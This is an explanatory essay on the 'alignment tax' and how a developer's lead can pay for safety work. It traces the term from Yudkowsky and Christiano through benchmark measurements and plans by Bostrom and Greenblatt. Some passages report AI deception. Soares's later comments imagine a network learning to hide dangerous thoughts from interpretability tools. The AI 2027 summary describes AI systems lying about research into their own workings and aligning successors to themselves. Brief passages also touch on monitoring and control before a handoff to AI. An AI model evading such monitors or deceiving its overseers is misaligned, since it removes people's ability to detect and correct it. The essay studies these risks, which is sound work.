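# The alignment tax and what a lead in AI development can pay for

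## What does it mean to say that a lead pays for safety?

An alignment tax is the extra time and resources needed to build an AI system that does what its developers intend, compared with building an equally capable system without that care. Writers on AI strategy often compare this tax with a developer's lead, which is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. A company that is six months ahead can spend almost six months on precautions before a less careful rival overtakes it, while a company with no lead falls behind as soon as a precaution slows it down. On this view, the size of the lead limits how many precautions a developer can take while staying in front.

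### The basic terms

The companies discussed here are frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They build a model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network acquires most of its knowledge and general ability by learning to predict very large amounts of text and other data. In fine-tuning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers can add precautions at either stage and can keep testing and correcting the model after training ends.

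Many of those precautions are meant to achieve alignment. In *Current work in AI alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020) defines an aligned system narrowly, as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. He distinguishes this from competence. An aligned system can still fail by misreading a request, and a very competent system can pursue something nobody asked for. Christiano expects that competence may improve with time, but that alignment will probably remain a separate problem even for more sophisticated systems. If he is right, alignment will require extra work, which is where the tax comes from.

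The alignment tax covers developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money, according to the reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the writing on the subject appeared. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its usefulness, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between, according to the entry. It could also be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), on training AI systems to follow the law, uses the term "alignment subsidy" for the case where a safety method makes the system better at its job.

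A lead here means a length of time, unless it is described as a gap in capability. Spending a lead means accepting a delay or a loss of capability for the sake of safety, which lets rivals get closer. Many authors call this "burning" a lead. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses the phrase for cases where a developer is far enough ahead to slow down on its own and work on safety without falling behind. He calls it "dropping out of the race" when a developer slows down even though others will pass it.

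Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capability rises much faster than before. The start of such a period may already be visible. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and sees its research from the inside, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Takeoff affects the value of a lead because a one-month lead then means a much wider gap in capability. It also affects when to use the lead. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which the leading companies keep their lead until AI is on the brink of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Only then do they pause to work on alignment, because they have very advanced systems to do the research with.

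### Setting the cost against the lead

The comparison starts from a premise that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states outright: building artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as people across the board, is faster and easier without regard for its safety. Suppose a developer could finish such a system in F months by the fastest route. The careful route takes T months longer and ends in month F + T. The nearest careless rival is L months behind, and finishes in month F + L. The developer can therefore finish first by the careful route only if

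F + T < F + L, which is to say T < L.

F drops out, so the same test applies to long and short projects. The exception is when care adds a percentage to the work instead of a fixed number of months, because T then grows with the project's length.

Suppose a developer's fastest route takes 12 months and its careful route takes 18. The careful route is 50 per cent longer, in line with the minimum that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Aligning adds time* (2017). If the developer has a 3-month lead, a rival taking the fastest route finishes in month 15. The lead covers half of the extra 6 months, and the developer has to find the other 3 elsewhere.

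| What the developer does | Developer finishes | Rival finishes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the fastest route | Month 12 | Month 15 | First by 3 months |
| Takes half of the extra time | Month 15 | Month 15 | Level |
| Takes all of the extra time | Month 18 | Month 15 | Second by 3 months |
| Takes all of it, and the rival takes 6 extra months too | Month 18 | Month 21 | First by 3 months |
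| Finds methods that give the same safety in 2 extra months | Month 14 | Month 15 | First by 1 month |

Dropping precautions until the work fits within the lead is the easiest course to carry out and the hardest to judge, because half of the extra months may not provide half of the safety. If a test scheduled for month 17 would have exposed a fatal flaw, a developer that stops in month 15 has spent three extra months on precautions and still has the flaw.

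A company can instead keep every precaution and lose first place. Carlsmith notes that a company that drops out can still publish safety research that others may use, and can devote more of its resources to that work. But the companies still racing continue to pose the risk.

An agreement with the rival changes this calculation most. If both sides add the same 6 months, the developer keeps its 3-month lead and doesn't have to use any of it for safety. Frontier developers have started to ask for such arrangements. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves, and are urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field. Amodei proposes coordination among companies in democratic countries, then between governments. He concedes that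 some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

Less demanding methods shrink T, the other side of the inequality. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes adding synthetic data to the ordinary pretraining mix so that the model has better tendencies before fine-tuning begins. The method needs no new algorithm or architecture and appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper argues for this approach partly on the grounds that developers are more likely to use a safety technique that is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly.

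### Cost, means and willingness

The inequality combines three questions: how large the cost is, whether the developer can afford it, and whether the developer is willing to pay it.

T depends mostly on engineering, and would be much the same if the developer had no rivals. Whether the developer can spend that time and stay ahead depends on L, which rivals can change overnight by releasing something better. Whether it is willing to depends on the people in charge and those they answer to. A developer with a 12-month lead could therefore decline to spend the 6 months in the example even though it would still be ahead afterwards, and one with a 3-month lead could insist on spending all 6 and lose its lead.

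According to LessWrong's entry, Christiano divides the problem into two parts. One is having the will to pay the tax, so that companies and governments bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is reducing the tax until developers would pay it anyway. This division doesn't include a lead, though a lead bears on both parts, since a company's will to pay may well depend on how close its rivals are. The EA Forum's entry on the same term comes closer to describing the role of a lead when it lists, among the ways to pay, coordination that allows groups to pay together.

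Developers may not do safety work even when the alignment tax is low. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that most of the best safety practices are basic ideas that have been available from the start, and that companies under competitive pressure do not adopt them without enforcement. If that is correct, the obstacle is sometimes neither T nor L. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly interprets the behaviour of American and Chinese developers as a rational choice to keep the alignment tax low for the sake of speed, and cites as evidence that major laboratories had shut down safety teams. This evidence is weak because a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, and the closure alone does not show whether the company lacked the resources for the work or did not want to do it.

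There is also evidence that a developer will give up some of its lead for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In a passage from the same essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The delay doesn't show how long the careful route is, and six weeks could be most of T or a small fraction of it.

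### What the comparison takes for granted

Comparing T with L requires assuming that they are in the same unit, that the developer knows both, that the rival does not react, and that arriving first matters. Each assumption can cause problems, and later sections test them against models and measurements.

A developer can make real sacrifices for safety without using up any of its lead, although some definitions of the alignment tax assume a delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for example, describes the tax as a burden of computing and time that slows development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking the extra computing for safety from capability research delays every later capability, while taking it from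 customers reduces their service but leaves the dates unchanged. In Gan's baseline, safety work that uses customers' share of the computing and is concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was lower to begin with. These figures depend on the calibration, and Gan treats the computing as already committed. If the company lost customers and revenue, and could then afford less computing, its development would slow after all.

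Even two quantities measured in months may not be comparable. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on Anthropic's six-week delay. The group estimated that it put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research went on. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. T in the inequality has to be the delay to the finish, which can be much shorter than the delay to one stage of the work.

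A developer also doesn't know T beforehand. In July 2017 Nate Soares wrote a list, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, about an imaginary team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it were reckless. The team wants alarms that go off when the system has a certain class of thought, but nobody designed the system for monitoring, so the team has to rework the code before it can even collect the data. In another item, the system turns out to be easy to trick or blackmail, and hardening it takes many months. Soares calls the list narrow, and its stories don't indicate how often such problems would occur. They do show how a developer can plan how to use its lead and only later discover that safety work will take longer than it expected.

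Informed people disagree widely about T. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. L is also disputed. In the passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei puts American frontier companies rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, works with a lead of 2 to 9 months for a leading company, while CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than one month of lead to use. These estimates of L differ partly because some measure the gap between companies today and others measure the gap that will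 remain when someone decides to use it.

The inequality also assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, but real rivals respond, sometimes in the developer's favour. Carlsmith gives a simple game between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent by its own estimate if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. It makes sense for a country to rush if its opponent is rushing. If the opponent is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh anything gained by winning. Both going fast and both going slowly can therefore be stable, and which one happens depends partly on what each side expects of the other. Carlsmith adds that a rival who does not believe in the danger may rush regardless. Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a plan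 that allows for this uncertainty, in which a company stops its capability research and resumes if its pause does not cause others to pause. The company uses up part of its lead to find out whether the rival will react.

Rivals may instead speed up when a developer hurries to enlarge L. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Carlsmith argues that if everyone races to build a lead to use for safety, perhaps nobody will end up with much of one.

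Finally, coming first has to make the developer safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and the fear that a rival might do so gives otherwise responsible people a reason to cut corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories whose commercial prize depends on when they arrive, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what they all have at stake. A developer in that position gains the market by arriving in month 14 but is still exposed to whatever its careless rival finishes in month 15. Arriving first makes it safer only if it can use the intervening month, and the system it has just built, to make the rival's system less dangerous or to stop the rival from finishing it.

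## Where did the idea of an alignment tax come from?

People who worried about dangerous AI were arguing about how much caution would slow development well before anyone called the slowdown a tax. One early argument concerned the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a forum exchange about the institute's plans, a questioner assumed that teams using heuristics, or whatever methods seemed to work, would develop AI faster than the institute, and asked how it planned to deal with the danger from those teams. The questioner argued that, all else being equal, a constraint slows a project down.

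One reply was that caution was not a handicap, because a team that set out to understand the problem should reach powerful AI sooner than a team that tried things and hoped. The questioner had also heard this from people at the institute and could make no sense of it, since clever rivals would try to understand the problem too and would fill the gaps by experiment. Another reply was that the institute could do the hard work long before anyone else had a reason to. The questioner saw no sign of that happening, because the institute was tiny and other organisations could outgrow it with moderate funding. Later events support the questioner on the first point, since today's frontier developers have advanced largely by training bigger networks and seeing what worked.

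### Yudkowsky's two projects

In February 2017, Yudkowsky put numbers on the disagreement in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, the source of the 50 per cent figure in the earlier example. He published it on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and framed the claim as a proposition for readers to vote on. He was answering people who accepted the orthogonality thesis, the view that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, but doubted that an aligned system would take much longer to build.

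He compares two projects with the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing resources. The first builds an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but staying careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent. The second takes every possible shortcut and builds an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on it. He claims that the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50 per cent more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time from start to finish, which extra staff can shorten only where people can do parts of the work simultaneously.

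If the fastest route takes F years, the careful route therefore takes at least F + min(F/2, 2) years.

| Fastest route | 50 per cent of it | Minimum extra time | Careful route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years |

For projects longer than four years, the two-year limit applies, so the careful route takes only a third longer on a six-year project. A developer with a lead of slightly more than two years could cover the minimum delay on a project of any length. But the claim sets only a minimum, and the real delay could be far longer.

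The claim is more modest than it looks, because a project that only just meets the 25 per cent condition fails almost three times in four. A developer that wanted a 90 per cent chance of success would presumably need longer, perhaps much longer. So the extra time T in the comparison with a lead depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

Yudkowsky's two projects also produce different systems. The careful team might build only a "Task AGI", a system for limited jobs, while the reckless team builds one without those limits. Most definitions of the alignment tax compare equally capable systems, and the careful team could take even longer to match the reckless system's abilities safely.

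### The argument from rockets and secure software

Much of the case rests on the extra time and money that reliability takes in other fields. Yudkowsky writes that most of the cost of a rocket goes on keeping it from exploding. A space probe needs extraordinary checking because nobody can repair it after launch. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the cost per line, by putting every part of the system through several reviews and layers of approval. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, had to keep their code smaller than that of the large Linux projects, and Yudkowsky guesses that approving each element added a lot more than 50 per cent to the time needed. He also suggests that surgeons need at least 50 per cent longer to operate on a human than they would to perform an equally complex operation on a large plant that they were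 allowed to kill one time in ten.

The extra time comes from building additional modules, enforcing some properties everywhere in the system, testing for longer, and waiting longer for changes to be approved. Teams also have to turn down quick solutions that would be fine if an explosion didn't matter. In a side comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky says that a project would need extraordinary luck to keep the extra time under 50 per cent if it had to meet two or more such demands at once. An advanced AI would have to meet several, including working in new conditions that nobody could test beforehand and avoiding even one catastrophic failure.

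Yudkowsky adds an argument about overengineering. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, probably longer than they were required to. Their builders didn't know how to make a bridge that only just stayed up, so they made everything stronger than necessary. Similarly, a team that doesn't fully understand its AI can't tell which part will nearly fail, so it has to strengthen them all. His other example is the Space Shuttle, where nobody knew in advance to reinforce only the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. But the *Challenger* disaster is better evidence about willingness to accept a delay than about hidden faults, because engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned about the O-rings before the 1986 launch, and managers went ahead anyway.

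Yudkowsky also argues from people's tendency to underestimate how long projects will take. In one experiment, students predicted nearly the same completion dates for their best and average cases, and they usually finished slightly later than their worst-case date. But the reckless project will run late too. If both projects take twice as long as planned, the careful one still takes 50 per cent longer, although the gap in months doubles. The percentage rises only if alignment work overruns proportionally more than capability work. Yudkowsky expects this because general intelligence might solve problems such as computer vision as a by-product but wouldn't produce alignment in the same way.

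These percentages are an informed person's guesses, not findings from a survey of finished projects. Yudkowsky presents the comparisons as ones that seem obvious to him.

### Do the comparisons fit neural networks?

The rocket comparison doesn't help much in estimating the size of the alignment tax for AI. The tax includes only the costs that a reckless rival avoids, and even a reckless rocket builder has to pay to prevent explosions, because a rocket that explodes delivers nothing. Similarly, an AI company with no interest in catastrophic risk will still spend heavily to stop its coding assistant from deleting customers' files, so a careful company is at no disadvantage when it does the same. The tax is the cost of guarding against failures that don't appear in ordinary use, such as a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do otherwise.

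The software comparisons are hard to transfer for a different reason. NASA's reviewers could approve every line of code because a person had written every line. Training a neural network sets billions of numerical weights, which nobody can review one at a time. Developers instead take care in how they choose data, train, test and monitor. This could make the extra time short, since fine-tuning usually needs much less computing than pretraining and a team can repeat it if it goes wrong. But if safety requires people to understand the system's insides, the extra time could be very long, because the developer must either wait for a scientific advance or build a different kind of system.

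Yudkowsky's list of what the tax would likely include points towards the second possibility. He expected the careful team to keep enormous neural networks out of any part of the system that people had to be able to trust, because such networks weren't transparent enough. In current frontier models, the enormous neural network is nearly the whole system. If this restriction is necessary, a careful team would have to build a different kind of system from the start, and 50 per cent is far too low. But the restriction can be dropped if testing and monitoring can stand in for understanding the network, and the figure may then be well below 50 per cent.

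The organisational delays Yudkowsky expected apply best to today's AI development, because none of them depends on hand-written code. He expected a careful team to build a separate AI to inspect the first one, and to question the system at length about the consequences of a plan before letting it act. People would have to approve major actions, which would limit the speed of everything else. The team would also stop work much sooner when something unexpected happened. But the same list includes keeping the system off Amazon's cloud, and frontier developers now routinely rent computing from the big cloud companies. Since they aren't following Yudkowsky's careful route, what they spend on safety is poor evidence for how long that route would take.

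The most important disagreement is over the comparison with a space probe. Developers routinely correct their models after release, but most of a probe can't be corrected after launch. People who expect AI failures to start small and visible will think ordinary software is the better comparison, since releasing early helps to find the faults. Yudkowsky expects the system to face new conditions that nobody could fully test, and expects a serious failure there to be final. If he's right, the comparison with a probe holds for neural networks as much as for any other machine.

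### Soares's list and the year of lead

Five months after Yudkowsky's article, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list of things that could force a leading team to stop and redesign its system. The imaginary team in the list has built its system from neural networks with a lot of end-to-end training, in which the whole system is trained at once instead of its parts being built and checked separately. Soares's examples therefore fit current AI better than a comparison with hand-written code does.

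Some of the trouble comes from parts of the system that depend on each other in ways nobody planned. The system loses the ability to ask its programmers clarifying questions after the team forbids it to think about ways of deceiving people. When the team tries to stop it from thinking about geopolitics, it can no longer think at all. It later turns out that one part had been managing an internal resource by getting another part to consider hypothetical questions about geopolitics.

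Other delays come from the way the team specifies goals. Suppose it wants a "nanofabricator", a machine for building things at a tiny scale. The team can set the system's objective only through rewards based on large amounts of data, and there are few examples of machines close to a nanofabricator to learn from. The team must then find another way to point the system at the goal, and each approach that Soares considers requires more redesign. Further problems appear only when the team makes the system more capable, for instance because one component begins to dominate the others.

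Soares expects that much of the work will remain after a team finds a fault. If the team removes symptoms without finding the cause, the warning signs will eventually disappear, but the system will be no safer. He also points out that adding a feature to Twitter is far harder than adding it to a simple copy written in an afternoon. Similarly, a safety method that works on a small research system may still take a long time to fit into a large one, so years of earlier research could reduce the final delay by less than people hope.

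Several items on the list take "many months" each. If a team needed three five-month redesigns, it would lose 15 months by doing them one after another, but only five if separate groups could do them at the same time. Soares doesn't estimate how far the repairs would overlap. Some items are also alternatives, as when one has the team trying to make a goal-directed system less goal-directed and the next has it trying to do the reverse.

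In the later comments where he called the list narrow, Soares also wrote that the real problem would come sooner and be "more embarrassing". The developers would have a big pile of tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a neural network, and some interpretability tools, which partly show what is happening inside it. Using the tools, they might discover that the system was trying to kill everyone, but they wouldn't know how to change it. If they trained it until the tools no longer detected such thoughts, it might learn to have them in ways the tools couldn't detect.

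The later comments make a different claim from the 2017 list. The team in the list knows roughly what it has to rebuild and needs months to do it. The team in the later comments could have a two-year lead and not know how to use it, and nobody can estimate T until somebody works out what to do.

An introductory note to the published list, which refers to Soares and Yudkowsky in the third person, turns their expectation into a requirement. According to the note, less careful groups will by default race ahead and destroy the world before careful ones can stabilise the situation. Preventing this would take a highly safety-conscious group with enough of a resource advantage to hope for a lead of more than a year, counting the ideas it has kept unpublished. The group would also need enough secrecy and security to protect that lead from leaks.

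The list gives no calculation for the figure of a year. By Yudkowsky's rule, a year's lead would cover the minimum extra time only if the fastest route took less than two years. A year is also a longer lead than American companies now have over one another, if Amodei is right that they are rarely more than a few months apart. The note adds a condition that no lead can satisfy at the last minute, which is that the developer has probably had to spend the preceding years steering towards kinds of AI that are relatively easy to align. It says that an attempt to align systems as opaque as the best ones then available would very likely fail.

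### Christiano's tax

Paul Christiano used the word "tax" for this idea in a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, in San Francisco. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* lists the talk, whose text appeared online in April 2020, as the first attested use of the phrase and notes that Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky. In the talk, Christiano imagines a tension between having an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. The tax is the gap between them, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

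Yudkowsky had compared the finishing dates of two projects. Christiano's definition doesn't mention time and covers any sacrifice of competence, so the tax could be a permanently weaker product that is finished no later. The meaning had therefore started to move away from time in the same talk that popularised the phrase.

Christiano included the tax in a larger map of the work needed to make AI go well, and posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape*. The map separates making AI aligned from making it competent and from coping with its effects on the world. A commenter under the post, writing for the Alignment Newsletter, notes that the map applies the tax to alignment but not to competence. The map also shows no tax on coping with AI's effects, but the commenter puts this down to a lack of space and expects that part to need extra work too, though perhaps not technical work.

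The talk also introduced the distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. Research can reduce the tax by improving algorithms that are already easy to align until they can compete, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that people already use.

Christiano illustrated the first approach with a choice between building systems that reason from beliefs people can read and understand, and optimising black boxes for good results. Someone who thinks the readable systems are easier to align can reduce the tax by helping them perform as well as the black boxes. Christiano described this as MIRI's outlook and said it was not especially unusual among academics. It also matches the advice, in the note to Soares's list, to choose an alignable approach years in advance.

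The second approach is to keep the black boxes and find training methods that align them without making them much worse. Christiano focused mostly on systems that learn, and he separated two cases. In the easier one, a human teacher understands the task well enough to demonstrate it or judge the results. In the harder one, the system has to do more than its teacher can. One of his proposals for the harder case, called amplification, starts with a group of people who answer a difficult question by dividing it into simpler ones. An AI learns to imitate the group's answers, and copies of that AI then take the group's place and teach a stronger successor.

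How useful a lead is depends on which of these approaches a developer takes. Improving a readable kind of AI helps only if it becomes competitive before developers commit to something else, and frontier developers have since committed to large neural networks. A company that switched now would have to rebuild much of its capability as well as make the new system safe, which would probably take far longer than any lead it has. For frontier developers, the practical way to reduce the tax is to align the networks they already train.

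### From years to benchmark points

Machine-learning researchers adopted the phrase soon afterwards. The EA Forum's entry on the term lists a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, as further reading. In 2022 papers on fine-tuning from human feedback, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked their own models for a tax. To measure it, researchers test a model on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, before and after fine-tuning. Any points the model loses are the tax. In Anthropic's experiments, small models lost points while larger ones held level or improved, so the researchers also wrote of "alignment bonuses".

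Wiktionary now defines the alignment tax as a loss of AI capabilities, without mentioning time, staff or money. This meaning probably caught on because a laboratory can run benchmarks whenever it likes, whereas nobody is going to build superintelligence both carefully and recklessly to measure how much longer the careful version takes.

But the before-and-after test makes a different comparison from Yudkowsky's. A reckless rival would also fine-tune its model from human feedback, because people find an untuned model hard to use and it would be harder to sell, so the rival could lose many of the same points. The standard of safety is different too. The fine-tuned model has to give answers that people rate as helpful and harmless, while Yudkowsky's careful project has to have better than a one in four chance of aligning an advanced AI that nobody can fully test in advance. So a tax of zero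 points in 2022 doesn't refute his estimate of 50 per cent more time, and a large loss of points wouldn't confirm it.

Comparing a loss of benchmark points with a developer's lead requires converting the points into time. If safety training lowers a model's score on a benchmark by 3 points, and frontier models are gaining 1.5 points a month on it, the developer has fallen back by two months. If a takeoff raised the rate to 6 points a month, the same loss would equal half a month. On an old benchmark where every leading model scores close to 100 per cent, the rate is almost zero, so the conversion gives no sensible answer.

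Even a good conversion leaves out delays that don't affect the score. A developer might finish training a model and then spend six months testing it, questioning it and building monitors for it, without changing its weights. The model's benchmark scores would stay the same, so the tax in points would be zero, but the developer would have lost a six-month lead if its rival had kept working.

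## How did strategy writers turn a lead into a budget for safety?

While machine-learning researchers measured the alignment tax in benchmark points, strategy writers continued to measure it in months and years. In 2014 they mainly warned that caution is a greater disadvantage in a close race. By 2025 they were writing plans for what a developer should do with a lead of a given length. The time available in these plans ranges from almost none to about ten years. The plans also differ over who holds the lead, which can matter as much as its length.

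### Bostrom and the cost of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about AI races in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises his concern: if several projects are close to building AI and the first to finish will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. This explains why developers in a close race cut corners, but it doesn't yet treat a lead as time that a developer could use for safety work.

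Bostrom connected a lead to safety in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) by asking what would happen if developers promptly published their source code and research. Everyone would have the same algorithms, so developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the front. Bostrom argued that the leader would then lose two options it might need.

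A lead gives a developer the option to pause. Some of the work of controlling an AI may have to wait until the rest of the system is finished, because it depends on the system's details. Bostrom supposes that this work takes six months. A leader could pause that long without losing its lead if it were nine months ahead, but not if openness had cut its lead to two months. He adds that a large pool of competitors probably includes at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger pool makes it harder for everyone to agree on restraint.

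The leader also loses the option of using a safe system that performs worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A lead in time can make up for this if the technology improves fast enough. If AI systems double in speed every d months, the leader needs a lead of

d × log₂(100) ≈ 6.6d months

for its safe system to match a rival's unsafe one. That is less than seven months if speed doubles every month, but more than six and a half years if it doubles every year.

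Bostrom thought the leader might have to accept the slower system only for a while. Better control methods might remove the handicap, or the leader might arrange enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching the more efficient and more dangerous kind. A lead could give it time for both the technical work and the negotiations, and later plans use a lead in both ways.

He also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders might notice dangers that a developer had missed, since people can test a system's abilities but can more easily fool themselves about its safety. He thought developers should share safety methods as long as this didn't reveal too much else. He was less worried about publishing ordinary research early on, because most of it would have spread anyway by the final stage, and a developer could become secretive later. But rivals have less reason to hurry if they expect to share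 the benefits of advanced AI, and they can't rely on openness as a promise of this if the developer can withdraw it at any time. Secrecy could lengthen a developer's lead, but it could also make rivals more determined to catch up.

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative and did not estimate how long real leads would be or how much risk would remain after a developer had used up its lead.

### Greenblatt's five plans

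Greenblatt estimated both in October 2025. He ordered his plans from A to E by decreasing political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do to prevent an AI takeover. Political will determines how much time there is for safety work.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for focused work on safety without that cooperation. Plan C relies on one leading company, which uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment.

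The company in Plan C is aiming for a handoff, the point at which people stop directing AI research and let AI systems manage the development of their successors. Greenblatt says a handoff after so little preparation could be "janky". In Plan D the company as a whole has little interest in the danger, but a small team inside it has some computing power to use for reducing risk. The team tries to get useful research out of the AI systems and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E almost nobody is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will.

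Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. In a 2026 response to an essay by Amodei, he considered a case that resembles Plan C, in which Anthropic was three months ahead. He thought that lead was an optimistic assumption for the company, and he put the risk of takeover in that case at perhaps 20 per cent. He thought that two or three years, spent well on safety, would make the risk substantially lower.

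Going from Plan E to a three-month lead at Anthropic lowers the risk by 55 percentage points, and going from there to ten years under an international agreement lowers it by another 13. The 55 points can't all come from the extra time, because a company in Plan E might also be three months ahead and not use the lead for safety. Most of them probably reflect the difference between a company that takes the danger seriously and one that doesn't.

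This helps explain why Greenblatt advises people to focus mainly on improving Plans C and D, although Plan A is much safer. A company's staff and managers can carry out Plan C or D without waiting for governments to agree. Still, even Plan A, the best of the five, leaves a 7 per cent risk of losing control of the future after ten years of work.

These are one researcher's judgements, and they depend on his view of how takeoff will go. Greenblatt doesn't think that current methods would work on systems vastly more capable than people. He also thinks that once AI systems do the research, many years of progress could happen in a single year. Developers could then reach such systems before anyone had improved the methods. He expects the risk to remain high with a three-month lead because that is very little time to replace most of what developers now rely on.

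### What a few months would pay for

Greenblatt and a colleague have since worked out Plan C in more detail. They assume that a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead and is willing to slow down for several months. They think the company should by default keep improving its AI systems until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and then pause. It would use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy enough for the handoff. It would keep some of the lead in reserve, because the systems will then need time to build their own successors carefully.

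The argument for waiting is that more capable systems do more safety research per month. A six-month pause would produce as much as a year of work at the old speed if AI made the research twice as fast, and two and a half years' worth if AI made it five times as fast. But the company has to work with increasingly dangerous systems until the pause, and the plan depends on monitoring and restricting them well enough. If those controls fail early, the company has taken the risk and may never reach the pause.

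The plan allows for exceptions. A company with an unusually long lead could pause sooner and still have enough time for a second pause later. If security were poor and Chinese developers were advancing mainly by taking American models and algorithms, they would slow down whenever the American companies did, so going slowly would use up almost none of the American lead.

The alignment tax still matters after the handoff. If the AI systems find a way to align their successors that takes few extra resources, the company can give the method to its competitors, who have little reason to refuse it. If the method takes many, competitors who are racing hard won't use it, and the company may fall behind by using it. It then has to outpace them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage their work.

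Greenblatt and his colleague call a takeover arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of 20 per cent. The colleague may be more pessimistic, and the plan also covers companies with a lead of only a month. Both writers expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the plan recommends.

Some people inside the companies doubt that any leader would be responsible enough. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he said, according to Axios. That is one person's opinion, but if he's right, the leading company may be closer to Plan D than to Plan C, however long its lead is.

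### From "AI 2027" to "AI 2040"

The turning point of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a decision about whether to use a short lead to slow down. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of the other companies. TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), describes how OpenBrain's AI systems lie about the results of research into their own workings and align their successors with themselves instead of with people. When researchers discover this, the people in charge have to choose between slowing down and racing on. The evidence against the AI is still speculative, and China is only months behind.

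The scenario has an ending for each choice. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues at full speed and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company goes back to systems that people can monitor more easily and rebuilds from there, using computing power that the US government has pooled from other companies. People survive, but a very small group ends up controlling superintelligence.

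In the slowdown ending, a few months are enough to solve alignment but not the political problem. The story illustrates how a lead might be used, but it can't show that the lead would be long enough. Kokotajlo himself now says that a few months probably won't be enough, in 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

That month his group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, whereas the first was a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also has shorter branches for governments that choose differently, and it labels them with letters much as Greenblatt does.

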